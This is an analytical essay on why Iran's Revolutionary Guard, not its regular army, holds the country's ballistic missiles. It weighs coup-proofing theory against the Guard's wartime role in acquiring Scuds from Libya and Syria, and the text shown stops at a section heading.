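# Why Iran's Revolutionary Guard, not the Regular Army, Holds the Strategic Missiles

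## Iran's two armed forces and where the missiles sit

Iran has two militaries. The regular army, which Iranians call the Artesh, served the Shah, the country's last monarch, until the 1979 revolution. It has ground, naval, air and air defence branches. Ruhollah Khomeini, the founder of the Islamic Republic, created the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (the Guard) that year to protect the revolution. Both forces answer to the Supreme Leader, a cleric who ranks above the elected president. Ali Khamenei was Supreme Leader from 1989 until US and Israeli strikes killed him on 28 February 2026, and his son Mojtaba Khamenei has held the office since 8 March 2026.

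The Guard controls Iran's longer-range ballistic missiles, which are rockets that burn their fuel early in flight and then fall towards their targets along an arc. In the United States, the air force and navy operate long-range ballistic missiles, as one would roughly expect of a state that has both services. Iran has both too, but it gives the missiles to the Guard, even though its regular air force has more than twice the personnel of the Guard branch that runs them. Iran's defence relies heavily on these missiles. According to the US Defense Intelligence Agency's *Iran Military Power* (2019), Iran took up ballistic missiles to strike distant enemies because it lacked a modern air force, and it came to own the largest missile force in the Middle East.

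### The two forces

The Defense Intelligence Agency's estimates of active personnel, from 2019, show how closely the two forces mirror each other.

| Branch | Regular army | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | 350,000 | 150,000 |
| Navy | 18,000 | 20,000 |
| Air | 37,000 (Air Force) | 15,000 (Aerospace Force) |
| Fourth branch | 15,000 (Air Defence Force) | 5,000 (Quds Force) |
| Total | 420,000 | 190,000 |

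The Guard also controls the Basij, a paramilitary organisation of regime loyalists with about 450,000 active reservists. All these numbers are uncertain. *Iran's Military Might*, a guide from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), put the Guard at only 125,000, using figures from the same year. *Constrained Shield* (Little 2026), which a US Central Command colonel drafted with the help of AI, still put the army at roughly 420,000, based on publications from 2019 and 2020. That total therefore does not account for losses in the June 2025 war, when Israel and then the United States struck Iran over twelve days, or in the far heavier war that began on 28 February 2026.

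The two forces have different jobs. *The Iranian Armed Forces* (Carl, 2025), an explainer for the Critical Threats Project, a Washington research group, describes an army built to repel invasion. The army has most of the manpower and nearly all the heavy equipment, such as tanks, helicopters, large warships and submarines. Many of its roughly fifty ground brigades are stationed near the eastern and western borders. The Guard's ground units are lighter and mostly stationed in and around the cities, where they can wage a guerrilla war against an invader or put down a protest. At sea, the Guard is responsible for the Persian Gulf, where it uses fast attack boats, mines and coastal missiles. The army's navy operates in the Indian Ocean and the Caspian, and the two forces share the Strait of Hormuz. The Guard's Quds Force, which has no counterpart in the army, arms, trains and directs allied militias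 abroad, including Hezbollah in Lebanon.

The Guard also gets more money than the army. According to the Defense Intelligence Agency, Iran's official defence budget for 2019 gave the Guard $6.09 billion (29 percent) and the army $2.44 billion (12 percent). That is about $32,000 per active member of the Guard and $5,800 per active member of the army. Counting every active Basij reservist as a member of the Guard lowers its figure to about $9,500, which is still well above the army's. The budget leaves out the Guard's companies and its income from smuggling.

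The army does get modern weapons, though. Its Air Defence Force received Iran's most advanced air defence weapons, the S-300 batteries that Russia delivered in 2016. Carl adds that a senior army officer has always commanded the national air defence headquarters, which directs both the army's and the Guard's air defence units. The leadership has therefore trusted the army with its best air defence weapons and the Guard with its best weapons for striking other countries. An explanation of who holds the missiles should account for this division.

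### The line of command

The Leader has two staff bodies below him. The General Staff sets military policy and passes on strategic guidance. The Khatam al-Anbiya Central Headquarters runs joint and wartime operations. It was active only in wartime until 2016, when Ali Khamenei made it a standing command separate from the General Staff. Iran's air defence headquarters and the Guard's construction conglomerate share the Khatam al-Anbiya name but are different organisations.

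From there the formal chain of command splits. One branch runs through army headquarters to the army's four services, and the other through Guard headquarters to the Guard's. Neither force commands the other. The president and the defence minister are outside this chain. The defence ministry develops, builds and buys weapons, while the president has influence through the Supreme National Security Council, which he chairs and which advises on policy but commands no one. In practice, Ali Khamenei sometimes bypassed both staff bodies and gave orders directly to lower commanders, as the Defense Intelligence Agency notes, and Guard leaders had close access to his office.

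On 10 August 2026 Mojtaba Khamenei told the chief of the General Staff, Ali Abdollahi, to "complete the process" of merging the staff with the central headquarters. *Iran Update Special Report, August 10, 2026* (2026), by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington group that follows the war daily, interprets the merger as an attempt to speed up wartime decisions and improve coordination between the army and the Guard, after two wars in which strikes killed many senior commanders. The order merges the two staffs but keeps the army and the Guard separate. Appointments made the same day confirmed Ahmad Vahidi as the Guard's commander, a post he had filled in practice since strikes killed his predecessor on 28 February. The institute could not independently confirm that Mojtaba Khamenei made the appointments himself.

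Army officers can rise to the top of this chain. Abdolrahim Mousavi, who commanded the army in 2019, was chief of the General Staff when he died in the 2026 war. His successor, Abdollahi, is a former deputy commander of the Guard's air arm, but his own deputy is an army general. The army is therefore excluded from the missiles at a lower level, in the units that keep and operate them.

### What the constitution assigns

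Article 110 of the constitution, in the Constitute Project's translation, *Iran (Islamic Republic of) 1979 (rev. 1989)*, gives the Leader supreme command of the armed forces and the power to declare war and peace and to mobilise. He appoints and dismisses the chief of the joint staff, the commander of the Guard and the other supreme commanders. He may also delegate some of his powers to another person. Under Article 111, a temporary council of three takes over his duties if he dies, but it needs the votes of three-fourths of the Expediency Council to declare war or replace those commanders.

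The Leader controls both the army and the Guard through his powers of command and appointment. Article 110 also empowers him to resolve differences between three bodies, almost certainly the branches of government. The Constitute Project's English translation calls them "the three wings of the armed forces", which suggests a power to settle disputes between the army and the Guard. But *Leadership in the Constitution of the Islamic Republic of Iran*, the English text on the website of the Office of the Supreme Leader, calls them "the three branches", and its Article 57 uses "branches" for the legislature, the judiciary and the executive.

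Article 143 of Iran's constitution makes the army responsible for guarding the country's independence and territorial integrity, "as well as the order of the Islamic Republic". Summaries often omit that last phrase, which gives the army, too, a duty to the political system. Article 144 also requires the army to recruit people who believe in the revolution's aims. Article 150 maintains the Guard so that it can continue "guarding the Revolution and its achievements", and leaves ordinary law to set the boundary between its duties and those of the other forces.

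None of these articles mentions missiles. One could even argue from Article 143 that weapons for deterring foreign attack belong with the regular army, which defends the territory. The constitution gives the Leader authority to command whichever force holds the missiles, but it does not explain why that force is the Guard.

### The Aerospace Force and its missiles

The Guard created its air arm in 1985, when it divided itself into ground, air and naval forces, and renamed it the Aerospace Force in 2009. Flying is now a small part of the force's work. Carl calls it the main operator of Iran's missiles and drones; it also has some aircraft and air defence systems and manages the military space programme. In 2017 it carried out Iran's first missile strike abroad in decades. It has since struck targets in Iraq, Syria and Israel, and it fired into Saudi Arabia in 2019 and Pakistan in 2024. Its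 al-Ghadir Missile Command operates the ballistic missiles and is the only missile command that the Defense Intelligence Agency names in its chart of the national command system. The army has some shorter-range missiles.

Short-range ballistic missiles are usually defined as flying up to about 1,000 kilometres, and medium-range ones between 1,000 and 3,000. The Zolfaghar, which USIP lists with a range of 700 kilometres, is short-range. From Iranian soil it can hit US bases in Iraq and along the Gulf but not Israel, which lies some 1,000 kilometres from Iran's nearest border. The Shahab-3, with a range of 1,300 kilometres, is medium-range and can reach Israel from western Iran. In 2019 the Defense Intelligence Agency put the arsenal's maximum range at about 2,000 kilometres and credited Iran with no intercontinental missile. It also found that the more accurate missiles were mostly short-range,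 although Iran was working on better guidance for the rest.

Nobody outside Iran has a firm count of its missiles. The Congressional Research Service (2026) called the size of the inventory uncertain in March. It cited a US general's 2022 figure of over 3,000 ballistic missiles of all types and a 2026 article's figure of more than 2,000 medium-range missiles, and said the effect of the 2026 strikes was unclear. Little, writing in June, was more confident. In his view, the two wars damaged the army's air defences, warships and airfields more than the Guard's missiles and drones, so the Guard now holds most of Iran's remaining means of retaliation. He gives no number of surviving missiles, so this is an officer's judgement.

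### Terms

A *coup* is an illegal attempt by the military or other state elites to remove the sitting ruler. Iran's best-known coup, in 1953, overthrew Prime Minister Mohammad Mossadegh and returned the Shah to power.

*Coup-proofing* means the measures a ruler takes to make a coup less likely to happen or succeed. In Iran, an Ideological-Political Organisation carries out religious instruction and political monitoring inside army units, which Little describes as a way of reducing fears of a coup.

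*Counterbalancing* is a form of coup-proofing in which a government keeps an armed force outside the regular army's command that could resist the army. The Guard's ground force, which has 150,000 troops under a separate headquarters, would fit that definition even if the Guard had no missiles.

The Aerospace Force has *custody* of most of Iran's ballistic missiles, meaning that it physically possesses them and is in charge of the people who operate them.

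*Launch authority* is the right to order a weapon fired, and someone other than the custodian may hold it. In May 2026 the Aerospace Force's commander, Majid Mousavi, said that his missiles were locked on the enemy and that "we are awaiting the order to fire", according to the state outlet Mehr News Agency's *Missiles locked, awaiting fire order*.

*Pre-delegation* means giving lower commanders permission in advance to fire under stated conditions. The Guard's ground force has prepared for something similar. It has 32 provincial units that, according to Carl, could operate independently if a strike destroyed the central leadership.

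### Chronology

- 1979: Khomeini founds the Guard after the revolution.
- 1980–1988: Iraq invades Iran, and the two countries fight for eight years.
- 1985: The Guard divides into ground, air and naval forces.
- 2016: Ali Khamenei separates the Khatam al-Anbiya Central Headquarters from the General Staff.
- June 2025: In a twelve-day war Israel kills the heads of the General Staff, the central headquarters and the Guard.
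- 28 February 2026: US and Israeli strikes kill Ali Khamenei and open the 2026 war.
- 8 March 2026: Mojtaba Khamenei becomes Leader.
- April 2026: The United States and Iran agree a ceasefire, but by September they are again trading limited strikes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026).
- 10 August 2026: Mojtaba Khamenei orders the General Staff and the central headquarters to finish merging.
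- 21 November 2026: The Guard unveils a new "missile city", by the account of Mehr News Agency's *العميد موسوي* (2026), a state media report in Arabic.

### Three explanations

Writers on Iran have given three explanations for the Guard's hold on the missiles, and more than one could be right. The first is that Iran's rulers feared a coup by the army they had inherited from the Shah, so they gave the strongest weapons to a force they trusted to stop one. The second is that the Guard formed its first missile unit during the war with Iraq, using weapons from abroad, and then kept what it had built. This fits the statement by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, that the Guard established the missile programme (FDD, 2023). The third is that, whatever the original motive, the missiles armed a force strong enough to dominate the Leader it was supposed to protect.

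## The view that the missiles went to the Guard to prevent a coup

In February 1979, Iran's revolutionaries took over an army that had served the Shah until the last days of his rule. They needed soldiers because Kurdish separatists were fighting the new government and relations with Iraq were getting worse, but they did not trust the ones they had. According to the coup explanation, they built up the Guard so that the army could not turn on them, and later gave it the missiles for the same reason. There is plenty of evidence that fear of a coup shaped the Guard, but much less that it determined who got the missiles.

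### The Shah's officers

The army split when the Shah fell, and a large part of it survived. *Stumbling out of the Gates* (Thaler 2023) traces the split to a few days in February 1979. On 8 February thousands of uniformed men, including hundreds of officers, marched in support of Khomeini. The next day about 800 air force technicians changed sides and won a battle against the Imperial Guards, who were still loyal to the Shah. On 11 February the commanders declared the armed forces neutral. Many soldiers then deserted, and the new chief of staff complained that in Tehran his army "did not contain even one soldier". But much of the old command structure remained, along with officers promoted by the Shah and trained by American advisers.

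Between February and September 1979 the revolutionaries executed about 85 senior officers and imprisoned or retired hundreds more, including every major-general and most of the brigadier-generals. A wider purge began in late September, when the new defence minister, Mostafa Chamran, called it the most important issue before his ministry. By early 1980 some 12,000 people had lost their posts, over 80 percent of them in the ground forces. By 1986 the total was over 23,000, nearly 17,000 of them officers. Mehdi Bazargan, the provisional prime minister, had argued in February 1979 that Iran needed the army for defence against other countries. The purges continued while he and his colleagues debated how extensive they should be.

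The officers who stayed worked under surveillance. The Guard put checkpoints at the entrances to army barracks, and religious judges sat at garrisons to try officers for "anti-revolutionary acts". The Ideological-Political Organisation placed clerics and agents at every level from the joint staff down to the platoon. They worked much like Soviet commissars, who served alongside a unit's commander and monitored the unit's loyalty. They also favoured officers from religious families for promotion.

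Meanwhile the Guard grew from about 6,000 men at its founding in May 1979 to 25,000 by mid-1980. Khomeini and his allies had formed it from militias and revolutionary committees that fought the Shah's forces. The leadership increasingly sent the Guard to fight Kurdish rebels, although the army had long experience of fighting insurgents. Thaler reads this as a deliberate attempt to give the Guard prestige and combat experience at the army's expense.

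### The Nojeh plot

In July 1980 the government uncovered a plot by ground force and air force officers to overthrow it. Iranians call it the Nojeh plot, after an air base in western Iran. Few details are certain, but the plan involved a great many people and required ground and air units to act together. The government learned of it in advance, from a leak or a deserter from the plot, and stopped it. The plot may have failed because of good surveillance, or because the plotters had recruited too widely, made the plan too complicated and failed to coordinate its air and ground parts. Another purge followed, further reducing the armed forces' readiness about two months before Iraq invaded.

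The participation of air force officers in the July 1980 plot is the detail that best supports the coup explanation. The air force had been one of the branches friendliest to the revolution, and partly for that reason the first purges had been lighter there than in the ground forces. After the plot, the leadership had a concrete reason to keep long-range missiles away from the air force, the branch that would most naturally have operated them. However, the link between the plot and the missile decision is an inference from the order of events. The plot had nothing to do with missiles, and the Guard formed its first missile unit only later, during the war with Iraq.

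### Parallel armies in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria

Other rulers in the region also had this problem. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) counts fifty-five coup attempts by officers in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, about half of them successful. James Quinlivan, a RAND Corporation analyst, wanted to explain why attempts had then become so rare, and why Saddam Hussein was still in power years after the 1991 Gulf War even though many observers had expected his generals to remove him. His cases are Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, so applying his account to Iran extends it beyond the countries he set out to explain.

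He found that all three regimes filled the posts that matter most in a coup with people tied to the ruler by family, tribe or religion. They kept a second armed force parallel to the regular one, and several security agencies that spied on the army and on each other. They also gave regular officers good technical training, and paid for all of these measures. Iran's system closely resembles theirs, except that it relies more on religious and revolutionary commitment than on kinship.

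Quinlivan argues that the parallel force has to be large, loyal and close enough to fight any disloyal troops that could reach the centres of government, though it does not have to be as big as the army or able to beat it in a civil war. It should report to the ruler through a channel outside the defence ministry. Its units should have the same kind of equipment as army units, so that anyone planning a coup has to take them seriously.

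The Guard meets most of these requirements. It has a separate headquarters, and its ground units are close to the cities. Saudi Arabia positioned its forces in a similar way. In the 1970s it moved the regular army to new military cities along the invasion routes and placed its National Guard, which recruits from tribes loyal to the royal family, in garrisons between the army and the capital.

Syria offers the best support for extending the argument to missiles. When Syria bought modern T-72 tanks, parallel forces around Damascus received the first ones. More went to two favoured armoured divisions, which passed their older T-62s on to the units facing the front line. The Defence Companies, a parallel force under President Hafez al-Asad's brother Rifaat, had first claim on both T-72s and new surface-to-air missiles. In Iraq, Saddam created a Special Republican Guard after 1991 to protect the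 regime from everyone else, including the ordinary Republican Guard. This unit reportedly did much of the work of hiding banned weapons from United Nations inspectors. Both rulers entrusted important weapons to the men they considered least likely to betray them. If Khomeini and Ali Khamenei thought the same way, that would help explain why the Guard got the missiles.

### How a counterweight stops a coup

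A coup usually depends on surprise. In the strategist Edward Luttwak's account, which Quinlivan follows, a small group takes over a critical part of the state and uses it to cut the government off from the rest. If the group moves fast, everyone else accepts the new rulers before they can organise resistance.

Suppose a general who commands an armoured brigade outside the capital wants to seize power, and every soldier between him and the presidential palace belongs to his own army. He needs the support of a few officers in key posts, and he can meet them without arousing suspicion because senior officers of the same army meet often. If enough of them agree, they may be able to take power without fighting.

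If there is a second force in the city under a separate headquarters, a general planning a coup has to assume that it will fight. A well-trained officer will want several times its combat power before he moves. Quinlivan argues that a nervous ruler might want competent officers for this reason, because they understand how much could go wrong. The general must therefore recruit more units, and every new recruit might talk. Suppose, for illustration, that each conspirator has a one-in-twenty chance of giving the plot away. The plot then stays secret 77 percent of the time with five conspirators, 36 percent with twenty, and about 5 percent with sixty. The plotters also need detailed plans, which the security services can find. The Nojeh plotters seem to have run into this difficulty.

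The general could try to win over the second force instead, but he rarely meets its commanders, and sounding them out is dangerous. They also have a reason to refuse, because the new rulers would probably disband or demote a force that existed to stop them, and could not credibly promise otherwise. So its members may keep fighting even after the plotters have taken the palace.

A second armed force can prevent a coup in two ways. Plotters find it harder to coordinate across separate commands, and the second force has an incentive to resist them. De Bruin (2018) compared these mechanisms in *Preventing Coups d'état* and found that resistance accounts for most of the effect. For Iran, this suggests that the Leader's protection depends mainly on how much the Guard's members stand to lose in a coup. Anything that raises the value of belonging to the Guard, such as its companies, its larger budget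 or control of the country's most prized weapons, should make them more willing to fight for the regime.

Quinlivan also describes a case in which rival forces openly blocked each other. In late 1983 Hafez al-Asad fell ill and began to suspect that his brother Rifaat, whose Defence Companies were the largest force in Damascus, meant to succeed him. Asad brought the Special Forces and part of an armoured division into the capital to reinforce the Republican Guard. The two sides faced each other for weeks in early 1984 before Rifaat backed down in a meeting with Asad, who later sent him abroad and cut the Defence Companies to a single division. Balancing rival forces worked, but the danger this time came from a force that Asad had created to protect himself, an example of the guardianship dilemma.

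### The argument applied to Iran

In his half of Golkar and Khalaji (2013), *The Islamic Republic's Will to Survive*, the political scientist Saeid Golkar says that authoritarian governments face threats from coups, popular uprisings and foreign intervention. He says Iran's most effective defence against coups was a parallel military, the Guard, which protected the leadership from the regular army. His longer report, *The Islamic Republic's Art of Survival*, extends the point to the Basij and to social organisations that keep supporters mobilised and opponents divided.

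According to Golkar, after the war with Iraq the regime strengthened the general command headquarters, the Leader's clerical representatives, and a counterintelligence apparatus, all of which watch the armed forces, including the Guard. Regular army officials oversaw the counterintelligence apparatus, so the army was helping to watch the Guard. By 2013, then, Golkar was describing a leadership that worried about both forces and used each against the other. A ruler in that position might be expected to split the missiles between them, because giving nearly all of them to one force protects him only against the other.

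Thaler explains why Iran adopted coup-proofing when other revolutionary governments did not. He argues that a coup can remove a government in hours, while rebellions and invasions take longer, so revolutionaries who inherit the old army will deal with it first. If the old army has disintegrated, they can turn to other enemies.

He contrasts Iran with Nicaragua, which also had a revolution in 1979. Nicaragua's National Guard fought for the dictator Anastasio Somoza to the end and then collapsed. The Sandinista rebels who took power built a new army under their own commanders and took in very few of the old guardsmen, mostly for technical jobs. The Sandinistas, who worried little about a coup, were very worried about an American invasion. They gave the new army their heavy weapons, including Soviet tanks, and saw no need for a second army to balance it.

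Iran's leaders did the opposite. They had known since at least mid-1979 that Iraq was planning an invasion, yet they spent the following year purging the army that would have to meet it. The purge is strong evidence of how much they feared their own officers. Thaler's theory is less well established. He developed it from the same two countries he uses to illustrate it, so their fit with it is not an independent test. He also does not discuss which force should hold which weapons. The natural extension of his theory is that if the Shah's army had dissolved as Somoza's did, Iran would have had only one military to give the missiles to.

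### The statistical record

Quinlivan picked three governments that had survived up to the time he wrote. A test of whether counterweights prevent coups must also include rulers who built them and lost power in a coup anyway. De Bruin (2021), in *6+1 Questions*, makes this criticism of much earlier research. Her own data, drawn from more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, news reports and other sources, record who supervised, staffed and equipped each security force in 110 countries over fifty years (1960–2010, according to De Bruin, 2021, *Mapping coercive institutions*).

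De Bruin's 2018 article combines statistical tests with evidence from sixteen case studies. Coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who had a counterweight. That protection matters because nearly half of all coup attempts succeed. But rulers with counterweights did not face fewer attempts, and the odds of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force. She thinks regular officers resent losing their monopoly on force and sometimes act before the new force is strong enough to stop them.

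According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, De Bruin's 2020 book finds that the added risk depends on what kind of force the ruler creates. New popular militias and intelligence services raise the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, but she found no statistically significant effect for presidential guards or militarised police. She compared four new counterweights. The two successful cases, Sierra Leone and Cuba, used paramilitary police, while Ghana created a presidential guard and Mali a popular militia. She also found that coup attempts are more likely to turn into civil war when an armed counterweight exists.

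The Guard of 1979 grew out of militias, so it most resembles the riskier kind of force. The Nojeh plot followed about fourteen months after its founding. The officers had other reasons to rebel, above all the executions of their colleagues, so the timing doesn't show that the Guard provoked the plot. De Bruin argues that new counterweights cause coup attempts, but she likewise acknowledges that, across her sample, she cannot rule out that rulers create them because they already see a coup coming. Iran's new rulers certainly feared a coup before they created the Guard.

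*Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, examines how a failed coup affects a dictator's ability to divide his armed forces. Iran fits this case only partly, because its leadership founded the Guard before the Nojeh coup plot, when desertions had left the army too weak to resist. The plot then discredited the army further and gave the clerics grounds for another purge, which may have made it easier to enlarge the Guard. Iraq's invasion two months later would have done that anyway, and the two effects can't be separated using one country's history.

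De Bruin's results are averages over many countries, and Iran could be an exception, so even a much larger effect would be weak evidence about why Iran gave the missiles to the Guard. Iran has had no successful coup since 1979, but its purges may explain that just as well as the Guard does. Thaler similarly argues that coups are less likely to succeed after revolutions because revolutions weaken and reorganise armies, whether or not anyone counterbalances them. More importantly, the tests concern the effect of having a second force, not of giving it a particular weapon. A force with rifles and trucks might protect the Leader just as well as one with missiles. The tests also do not examine whether a ruler chose the force's weapons with coups in mind.

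### The cost on the battlefield

Coup-proofing tends to make armies worse at fighting other armies, and Iran is a good example. When Iraq invaded in September 1980, Iran's army had shrunk from 285,000 men to about 150,000, and the air force from 100,000 to 70,000. Thaler, drawing on military histories and captured Iraqi documents, reports that the army could deploy barely half of its 1,735 tanks and 1,000 artillery pieces. The air force could fly about half its aircraft. It could not raid Iraq's radars and air defence batteries, because the few crews trained for such missions were in prison.

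Dividing the military also weakened it. Army troops refused orders from Guard commanders, and Guard troops refused orders from army commanders. The two forces ran separate supply systems and sometimes fired on their own side, and Iranian ground troops shot down Iranian aircraft. In the opening weeks of the war with Iraq, the Guard faced Iraqi armour without support from Iranian tanks that were available nearby. By February 1981, a US assessment put Iran's forces in the conflict at 57,000 ground troops and 350 tanks, against Iraq's 110,000 and 1,740.

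Fear of coups was only partly to blame for this. American technicians had left, Western suppliers had stopped filling orders, and many of the missing soldiers had deserted during the revolution. Iran also recovered well enough to drive the Iraqis out of most of its territory by the summer of 1982. Brown, Fariss and McMahon (2015) point out that Khomeini then purged the army again of officers who had served the Shah, although it now had a new group of experienced commanders. This later purge is stronger evidence because Khomeini was still willing to give up military skill for loyalty after seeing the damage that did over two years.

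Brown, Fariss and McMahon argue that coup-proofed states look for other ways to defend themselves when they face foreign enemies. They test this with worldwide data from 1970 to 2001, measuring coup-proofing partly by how evenly a country divides its ground troops among separate organisations. They find that coup-proofed states are more likely to pursue chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and to form alliances. Saddam, for example, feared that a conventional army large enough to beat Iran could also overthrow him, so he turned to chemical weapons. States hide such weapons programmes, so the data must miss some of them. The researchers expect those gaps to make the link harder to detect, so the real link would be, if anything, stronger than the one they found.

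Their tests do not include ballistic missiles, but the argument extends to them fairly easily. A missile crew can hit a target several hundred kilometres away without trained pilots or the coordination between tanks, infantry and aircraft that Iran's divided forces found so hard. Missiles also suited a country that could not buy modern aircraft, which is the reason the Defense Intelligence Agency gives for Iran's interest in them. The purges and the arms embargo therefore both encouraged Iran to rely on missiles, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

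Coup-proofing may help explain why Iran wanted missiles, but it does not follow that the Guard had to have them. Brown, Fariss and McMahon count ground troops and deliberately exclude the people who look after special weapons, so their results have no bearing on which force keeps those weapons. Iran could have made up for its army's weakness by giving the army missiles. A missile brigade needs relatively few men, so the leadership could have filled one with carefully chosen officers and surrounded them with clerics and informers.

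### From a loyal force to a missile force

The biggest problem with the coup explanation is that ballistic missiles are of little use for stopping a coup. A missile with a range of 1,300 kilometres is not a practical weapon against tanks on a Tehran street. Quinlivan calls the parallel military "almost inherently a ground combat force", since its job is to prevent troops from reaching the centres of power, which takes infantry and armour near the capital.

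If Iran's leaders had distributed weapons mainly to prevent coups, the Guard should have received the tanks, as its counterparts did in Syria. But the army has nearly all of Iran's heavy equipment. It also kept the main air force, even though air force officers had joined the Nojeh plot and a fighter-bomber is far more useful to plotters than a ballistic missile. In 2016 it received the S-300 air defence batteries as well. Distance partly explains why the leaders let the army keep the tanks, since many are near the borders, hundreds of kilometres from Tehran, but aircraft can cover that distance in less than an hour.

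Quinlivan's argument can also be used against this view. He observes that a parallel force lets a ruler build a larger regular army with more confidence, because that force would protect the ruler if the army rebelled. By that logic, the Guard's ground troops made it safer to give the army missiles.

In a better version of the coup explanation, the Guard holds the missiles to keep them from the army, not to use them in street fighting. If army officers captured Tehran, the Guard would still control Iran's main means of hitting Israel or American bases, and it would have strong reasons to resist the new rulers. They would have to defeat the Guard or bargain with it before they could defend the country. Officers who foresee this may decide not to attempt a coup. If the army held the missiles, the plotters would control Iran's deterrent from the first day, and foreign governments would have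 more reason to deal with them. The missiles also bring the Guard money and status, which give it a larger stake in the system and make it more willing to resist a coup.

This argument is coherent and fits De Bruin's finding about resistance, but it is a reconstruction. Golkar and Thaler provide good evidence that coup fears explain the Guard's existence and the army's weakness, but no evidence that anyone weighed these considerations when the missiles were assigned. A force that a ruler creates against coups can acquire weapons for other reasons. Iraq's Republican Guard had one brigade in 1980, when its job was to protect the regime. It grew to about seven by 1986 and then to twenty-eight, mainly because Saddam feared losing the war with Iran. Iran's Guard was fighting the same war when it formed its first missile unit.

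### What we should observe if this view is right

The most direct evidence would be a record of the decision. If the coup explanation is right, minutes, memoirs or speeches from the mid-1980s should show that Iran's leaders considered giving the missiles to the regular army and rejected it as disloyal. The explanation would be much weaker if these sources showed that the leaders chose the Guard for its foreign contacts or enthusiasm, or that nobody considered the army.

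If the leadership wanted to prevent a coup, it should also have been strictest about the missiles that plotters could use. A short-range missile within range of Tehran threatens the government more than one built to hit Israel, so the army's short-range missiles should be stationed far from the capital or closely supervised. If they are within range of Tehran and not closely supervised, fear of a coup is probably not why the army lacks longer-range ones.

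If the Guard originally got the missiles because the leadership feared the Shah's officers, at least some longer-range missiles should have moved to the army by now. An officer who was 25 at the time of the revolution would be 72 in 2026, and the army has spent more than four decades recruiting believers in the Islamic Republic. The leadership has also trusted at least one former army commander, Abdolrahim Mousavi, to head the General Staff, which oversees both forces. But the Guard still has the missiles, which suggests either that the Leader came to fear the new army as well, or that something else keeps the arrangement in place, such as the Guard's power to defend what it holds.

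Finally, if the Leader was this afraid of coups, we would expect him to have been wary of the Guard too. He would have kept the right to order a launch for himself and placed people in the missile units who reported to him outside the Guard's chain of command. If Guard commanders could fire the missiles on their own authority, guarding against a coup by the regular army would have left him dependent on the Guard.

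## The view that war and foreign supply put the missiles in the Guard

The rival explanation is that the Guard went abroad to find missiles to fire back at Iraq after Iraqi missile attacks on Iranian cities. If this is right, the Guard could have acquired them without anyone comparing its loyalty with the regular army's. This accounts for how the Guard got the missiles better than the coup explanation does, but it explains less convincingly why the Guard still has them decades after the war.

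### Iraq's attacks

The CIA's wartime assessment *Iran-Iraq* (1986) estimated that Iraq had fired at least 177 surface-to-surface missiles since late 1980. The missiles hit at least 19 cities and, according to Iranian press reports, killed at least 1,400 civilians and wounded another 6,400. They included Soviet FROG-7 rockets, with a range of 70 kilometres, and Soviet Scud-B ballistic missiles, which carry a one-tonne warhead about 300 kilometres.

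Iran could not reply in kind. The Shah's missile programme had collapsed after the revolution, according to USIP's *Iran's Missiles*, so the Guard had no army missile brigade to take over. The regular air force, which had more than 400 combat aircraft under the Shah, was by then short of spare parts and trained pilots. The CIA thought Iran probably began using missiles in 1985 to hit Iraq without losing more of its scarce aircraft.

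The missiles therefore took over a job that had belonged to the regular air force. The army's commanders had also worried about Iraq's missiles from the start. In October 1980, the Joint Staff ordered its forces to try to destroy the launchers or intercept the missiles in flight. The war explains why Iran wanted missiles, but does not by itself explain why they went to the Guard.

### The Guard as a buyer

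How the two forces bought their weapons explains much of why the Guard holds the missiles. During the war, the Guard had its own supply ministry, while the defence ministry supplied the army. Mohsen Rafiqdoost, who ran the Guard's ministry, said in an interview reported by Al-Monitor (2016) that he began by buying 2,000 Kalashnikovs and 500 RPG-7 grenade launchers, later got weapons from Syria and Libya, and eventually made contact with North Korea. The army had lost its American suppliers, but the Guard already dealt with the governments willing to help Iran get ballistic missiles.

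In August 1984 Rafiqdoost led a delegation to Syria and Libya to look for missiles, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Missile Milestones* (2026). The group included the Guard's deputy commander, Yahya Rahim Safavi, and the head of its artillery, Hassan Tehrani Moghaddam. Iran Watch names no army officer in the group. President Hafez al-Asad of Syria supplied no missiles but offered to train Iranians to use them, and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya agreed to supply Scud-Bs. This account conflicts with USIP's, which lists Syria as a supplier of Scuds too.

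IRDC's *Libya and the Scud, the onset for Iran turning into missile power* (2015), an Iranian history sympathetic to the Guard, reports that Libya and Syria themselves invited Rafiqdoost in the summer of 1983. If so, the two governments had picked the Guard as their partner before Tehran had any missiles to assign. The two accounts may describe different trips, or one may have the date wrong.

### Tehrani Moghaddam's unit

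In October 1984 the Guard set up a missile team inside its artillery, with Tehrani Moghaddam in command and Amir Ali Hajizadeh as his deputy. Tehrani Moghaddam took 13 men to Syria for training, while Hajizadeh helped set up the first missile base near Kermanshah, in western Iran. Libya's first shipment arrived in December, with eight missiles, two launchers and a team of Libyan advisers.

Tehrani Moghaddam was about 25, had an associate's degree in industry, and had founded the Guard's artillery unit in 1981. Mohsen Rezaei, who commanded the Guard during the war, says he asked three other Guard commanders who should lead the missile unit, and they agreed on Tehrani Moghaddam. Mehrabi (2019), in *Hassan Tehrani Moghaddam*, repeats this account but cautions that official praise of Tehrani Moghaddam is often exaggerated and sometimes impossible to verify. Iranian officials call him the father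 of the missile programme, a title he thought Rafiqdoost deserved more. He died in 2011 in an explosion at a Guard base near Tehran.

Iran fired its first Scud in March 1985, at an oil installation near Kirkuk. The CIA counted 13 that hit Iraq by mid-June, 12 of them in Baghdad. It reported that the Guard was responsible for the missiles but relied on Libyan advisers to help fire them. The CIA's report is better evidence than the later memoirs because American analysts wrote it at the time and had no reason to flatter the Guard. IRDC also gives the Libyans a large role, saying that Libya delivered 30 missiles and that Tehrani Moghaddam's team came into action only with the last nine.

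The Guard's advantage over the army was that it had found the supplier, not that it knew more about the missiles. In the summer of 1984 the Guard had no experience with them, and the army could presumably have sent 13 officers to Syria as well.

### North Korea and the count of launches

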